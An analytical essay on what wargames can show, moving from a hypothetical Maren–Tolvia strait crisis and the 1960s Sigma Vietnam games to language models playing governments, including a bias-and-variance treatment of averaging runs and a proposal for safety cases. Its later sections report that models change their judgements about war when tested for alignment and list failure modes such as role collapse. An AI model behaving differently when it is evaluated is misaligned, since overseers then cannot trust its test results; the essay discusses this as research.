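Maren's navy can learn something from a Red that is nothing like Tolvia. If Red mines the strait and Maren's nearest minesweeper is nine days away, the escort plan fails, whoever lays the mines. The claim is only that Blue's plan fails *if* the adversary does X. It depends on Tolvia having mines and on the referee being right about how long they take to clear, but not on any theory about Tolvia's president. Van Riper's surprise attack in Millennium Challenge supports a claim of this kind, provided that the simulation modelled his boats and missiles realistically.

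Maren still needs some idea of how likely Tolvia is to lay mines before it buys minesweepers, because it can't prepare for everything. A rough idea may be enough, especially if the remedy is cheap.

Games are much better for discrediting plans than for approving them. If the escort plan survives 100 games, it has survived only the moves that Red made in them. To conclude that it would survive the real Tolvia, Maren again needs a Red that plays Tolvia accurately, or at least one that is very good at finding weak points.

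### What the Sigma games got right

The US military's games about Vietnam are a historical test of the full argument. From 1962 to 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series called Sigma, in which officers and officials played Washington, Hanoi and other parties to the war. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the games repeatedly ended with the United States stuck in a long, costly war after its bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. Red's players in the 1962 game said that they were trying to win even if it took years, while Blue seemed to be trying not to lose.

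Sigma I-64 took place from 6 to 9 April 1964. The archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I 64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 players and free adjudication. *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, an account by the CIA officer Ford, reports that the game ended with North Vietnam still increasing its pressure on the South despite heavy bombing. Blue could either expand the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or begin to withdraw and lose prestige. The real sustained bombing of the North began early in 1965, and Hanoi held out.

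Above all, the game had to portray correctly how Hanoi's leaders weighed their factories against control of the whole country. Walt Rostow, who led policy planning at the State Department, had argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make Ho Chi Minh hold back, because he now had factories to protect. An interagency group of intelligence officers examined this idea and concluded in March 1964 that Hanoi cared more about uniting Vietnam and would persevere. Rostow's view of Ho looks a lot like mirror-imaging, since it assumed that Ho valued what an American planner might expect a government to value.

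Evidence from outside the games supported the analysts. According to the Hoover Institution, RAND interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and some defectors, and reported that the fighters were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonialists. Interviews like these can support a claim that a simulated adversary resembles the real one, although fighters in the South were an imperfect guide to leaders in Hanoi.

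The game itself added less evidence. The analysts' report came out less than three weeks before Sigma I-64, and Ford notes that the intelligence agencies were well represented on the game's teams. The simulated Hanoi may have held out mainly because the players already believed that the real one would. They were right, but if the game's outcome only reflected their belief, it was not independent evidence for it.

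In 1964 George Ball, the under-secretary of state, asked his superior why they were considering air strikes when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Ball was right about the bombing, but a game couldn't demonstrate it, because players and referees decided how much bombing the simulated Hanoi could stand. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, furiously accused the organisers of Sigma I-64 of rigging it. He was wrong about what bombing would achieve, but he had a point about the method, since free adjudication let the referees make bombing fail in the game without intending to cheat.

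Two CIA officers who had played in Sigma I-64 found it unrealistic in the other direction. They wrote to their director that players had too easily assumed attacks on the North would make Hanoi call off the Viet Cong, and that the game had seriously underestimated American and world opinion. Supporters and skeptics of more bombing could both object to the same game, and nobody had an agreed way to settle which objection was right.

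### Sigma I-66 and the missing misses

The scenario for Sigma I-66, in September 1966, described a very different North Vietnam. A typhoon had destroyed the rice crop, American bombing had impoverished the country, and its army was losing in the South. Ho Chi Minh secretly offered to withdraw his troops in exchange for an end to the bombing, a gradual American withdrawal and free elections. Control made Blue stop its air attacks and ruled out a Chinese invasion. The real North Vietnam kept fighting and took Saigon in 1975.

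The game portrayed Hanoi inaccurately, but it wasn't a failed forecast. The designers assumed that North Vietnam was willing to compromise because they wanted to study how to wind down the war. An official would have been wrong to cite the game as evidence of that willingness, because it was an assumption in the briefing.

The game still produced a useful conditional finding. When play ended, about 100,000 armed Viet Cong remained in South Vietnam, and a player pointed out that Blue hadn't explained how to get rid of them. Blue's plan for peace had a serious gap even if Hanoi agreed to everything, so the players could find the gap without portraying Ho Chi Minh accurately.

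People remember Sigma mostly for its successes. Norman Kempster's 1985 Los Angeles Times article about one of the 1964 games was headlined *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. In its report of a 2024 event, the Hoover Institution credits the series with predicting the dates on which the United States would begin bombing and land Marines at Da Nang, a commitment of up to 500,000 troops, and massive discontent at home.

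These matches are striking, but they all concern American behaviour. The players were Americans, and by the spring of 1964 President Johnson had already ordered planning for air strikes that could begin at 30 days' notice. Someone who knew of those plans could have predicted American moves well without understanding the adversary.

Selection also makes the games' predictive record look better than it is. The Pentagon ran four or five such games a year, or at least 40 in a decade. If each had a 10% chance of resembling later events by luck, about four would do so, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. Historians would naturally write about those four. The Sigma games probably did better than luck, because they were right more than once about Hanoi's endurance, a central question. But games from one agency, with similar players and briefings, aren't independent confirmations.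 Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover audience not to judge a game by whether it predicted the future.

A fair test would use every surviving report, including the dull ones. Hoover's archive holds documents from six Sigma games. Before scoring anything, researchers could list each checkable statement about Hanoi and mark the ones the designers had assumed. They would also need a comparison, such as the intelligence estimates of the same years, which had a mixed record. Ford describes an estimate on South Vietnam whose first draft was gloomy. Senior officials had it softened, and in April 1963 the final version concluded that communist progress "has been blunted". Within months, President Diem was dead and the government in Saigon was in deep trouble.

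### Whether a model can stand in for people

Using a language model to play Hanoi would also raise the question of whether a machine should play that role at all. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to use AI-only games to explain human conflict. They argue that a game draws out human players' professional beliefs, institutional knowledge and attitudes to risk, which the players might never mention in an interview. A game between models instead treats strategy as a search for the best response.

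They would still use models to organise hundreds of pages of notes after a game and to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. They write that none of the uses they favour requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement. That is true of organising notes but doubtful for helping players. A model can list *possible* responses without accurately simulating the adversary, but to pick out the *likely* ones it must resemble the real government as closely as a model that replaces a player.

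League and Dawson agree that AI-only games reveal more about models than about how people would fight a war. But they argue that machine decision-making deserves study in its own right, because people and AI systems may soon make strategic decisions together. They would define a wargame as a method for studying decision-makers of any kind. Since neither pair thinks the behavior of models shows how human governments would act, much of their dispute is about what to call a wargame.

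League and Dawson also suggest that knowing which models an adversary uses could help predict its decisions. This could strengthen the argument about Tolvia, because if its ministers consult a known model, organisers can test the same software. But the ministers may ignore its advice, and their version of the model, its instructions and its secret data would probably differ from the organisers'. The language of the questions could also affect the answers. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models gave answers friendlier to a regime when people questioned them in the language of a country with strict control of the press.

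The practical case for AI players is that human games are expensive and the right players are hard to get. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* estimates that a typical analytical game for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Good players are busy, and it is very hard to get Chinese or Russian citizens with government connections to play at a Washington think tank. The paper proposes training models to emulate these roles, including an enemy's doctrine and strategic culture. It also proposes having models write several different paths to the same crisis, because designers tend to start from the worst case.

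These are good reasons to use models for practice and for exploring many starting points, but they aren't evidence that the models are accurate. CSIS points to studies in which synthetic answers matched the response patterns of groups in a population. Researchers can check those answers against surveys of thousands of people, but a president's inner circle may have a dozen members and no survey to check against.

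In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever conduct a matrix game the way a professional would. In a matrix game, players argue for why their moves should succeed. She writes that a model has no grudge against the facilitator and doesn't forget things the way people do. It also draws on more information than the best-informed expert, which she considers a disadvantage.

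Some of her objections are stronger than others. A player's grudge against the facilitator has no counterpart in a real crisis, so losing it may do no harm. Forgetting and ignorance matter more, because a real president decides with a partial memory of past disputes, and a model that can recall hundreds of naval incidents will play a different president. Organisers can limit what they tell a model, but they can't easily remove what it learned in training. This makes accurate play difficult, but it doesn't justify Cohen's use of the word "ever".

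### Testing a theory instead of a country

Researchers can also use models without claiming that the models resemble any government. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 short games to test theories of international relations. In each period, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

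The basic game had two players, who didn't know how long it would last and couldn't communicate. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time and ran 80 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
| --- | --- |
| Basic game | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Players know that there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Players can send public messages | 43% |

The directions of these effects match standard theories. Part of the increase with three players is arithmetic, since one more player can start a war. But each player was also more likely to attack. By Chupilkin's counts, 49% of players attacked in the basic game and 62% in the three-player game.

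The models may have produced the unanimous result with ten periods by reciting the theory that the experiment was testing. A standard textbook proof shows that two rational players in such a game should attack at once. Each would attack in the last period, so neither gains by holding back in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Gemini wrote that it would use "backward induction", the name of this proof, and then worked through it. League and Dawson share this concern, and propose changing historical scenarios gradually from the record to find where a model stops reciting and starts reasoning.

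Chupilkin declines to generalise the results to states and presents the method as a way to test intuitions and generate hypotheses. That restraint is appropriate because the models differed so much that no single rate of war could describe "AI", let alone governments. Across all four versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 33% of those played by Anthropic's Sonnet. In the basic game, Sonnet never went to war in 20 attempts, and more runs of Sonnet alone would not have shown how unusual it was.

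### Why a thousand runs don't remove bias

League and Dawson compare this problem to a butcher with a thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong weight.

The mathematics is short. Let the quantity of interest be the probability that the real Tolvia would reject the offer, and let models estimate it by playing Tolvia many times. The result of each run differs from the true value for three reasons:

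- *b* is the bias that all the models share, for example because they all learned from similar text or received the same misleading briefing.
- τ (tau) is the typical size of the differences between models, after allowing for the shared bias.
- σ (sigma) is the typical size of the differences between runs of one model.

If organisers run *m* models *n* times each and average everything, the shared bias stays at *b*. The differences between models partly cancel, so their variance falls from τ² to τ²/m. The differences between runs cancel across all *mn* runs, so their variance falls to σ²/(mn). If these differences are independent, the expected squared error is

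b² + τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

Its square root gives the typical size of the error. The table uses invented values of 15 percentage points for *b*, 20 for τ and 40 for σ. The value for σ is about right for a yes-or-no decision that a model makes one way in 80% of its runs.

| Models | Runs of each | Typical error in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 47 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 200 | 17.5 |
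| 20 | 50 | 16 |

With these values, five models run once each are as accurate as one model run a thousand times. Organisers who relied on the thousand runs would also be far too confident, because their usual margin of error, about 2.5 points, would reflect only the differences between runs. The typical error is ten times as large.

Adding more models or runs never gets the error below 15 points. Real models do seem to share tendencies that averaging wouldn't remove. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites an evaluation, built on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. The game can also add to the shared bias. If a prompt penalises escalation, as the one in the Arctic game did, a dozen models could all become too cautious. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models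 also change their judgements about war when researchers test their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Repeating the same test wouldn't remove that change.

Five models may also amount to fewer than five independent ones if some of them were trained on the others' output. The formula includes whatever the models have in common in *b*, so organisers who assume that their models are independent will underestimate *b*.

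To measure *b*, organisers have to compare the models with an external benchmark. League and Dawson suggest mathematically optimal play, historical cases and human players. A comparison with optimal play would show whether a model is a good strategist, but a real government may not be one. Historical cases are more relevant, but a model's training data may include their outcomes. Human players have their own biases, as the Sigma games illustrate. Payne also says AI simulation is valuable for strategic analysis only if it is calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning. Nobody can yet calibrate it for decisions to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power, because no government has ever used them that way.

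The formula also applies to human games, with teams in place of models. Running 100 teams of American officers averages out their individual habits, but not the beliefs about Tolvia that they all share.

### Matlin's demand for a safety case

In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the use of language models in open-ended wargames and offered recommendations for deploying them. Matlin (2026) is much stricter in *Position*, arguing that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or a response to a crisis unless it has an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it.

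His main reason is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. He names five ways for such games to fail. In a game about Maren and Tolvia, they might look like this:

| Failure | Possible example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision laundering | Maren's navy already wants more frigates and cites the game as neutral support for buying them |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that Maren's offer fails, and nobody can establish why |
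| Role collapse | Tolvia's president gradually starts to reason like a helpful assistant |
| Escalation through adjudication | Tolvia orders a warning shot, and the model's ruling turns it into a sinking |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Every game ends in a blockade or talks because the models try only familiar moves |

Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety for this kind of use. But how hard it would be to write a safety case depends heavily on the claim. To justify withholding the private offer because the simulated Tolvia kept rejecting it, Maren's organisers would have to defend the claim that the simulated Tolvia resembles the real one, and at present they probably couldn't. To justify the warning about mines, they would need good data on mines and a log of the rulings. Matlin's condition is therefore close to a ban on using models to forecast an adversary,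 but it still allows using them to find weaknesses in a plan.

Matlin's preferred use for open-ended games today is stress-testing AI agents that influence decisions. Organisers could put Maren's AI adviser through hundreds of crises with false reports, angry allies and strange demands. If it recommends sinking a ship because of a forged message even once, they have found a real fault, whether or not the simulated Tolvia was realistic. He adds that passing such tests doesn't amount to a safety case. If the adviser makes no serious mistake in 100 independent games, its true failure rate in games of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and its rate in a different kind of crisis would be unknown. If models judge war differently when someone is testing them, even the 3% limit may not hold in real use.

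The best reply to Matlin is that human wargames don't meet this standard either. CSIS cites a 2023 study by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which found barriers to accessing wargame data and no standard education or qualifications for the military services' wargamers. Sigma I-64 had free adjudication and no safety case, yet a senior official used a game of this kind to argue against bombing. Decision laundering and opaque rulings are much older than language models. League and Dawson therefore want to judge AI players against human play rather than perfection.

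This argument supports raising the standard for human games more than it supports exempting AI games. A model's mistakes can spread further because many organisations may use the same model, whereas human teams vary somewhat. A model also makes it easy to run a thousand games and get a misleadingly small margin of error. Human role-play also has a modest record of prediction. Green's role-players were right 62% of the time across eight real conflicts, and nobody appears to have published a similar record for models playing governments.

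Researchers could compare people and models by having both act out real disputes. The disputes would need to have ended after the models' training and to be disguised, as Green's were. With 50 disputes for each group, the formula for small games puts the smallest reliably detectable difference in accuracy at about 28 percentage points. Giving both groups the same disputes should make somewhat smaller differences detectable.
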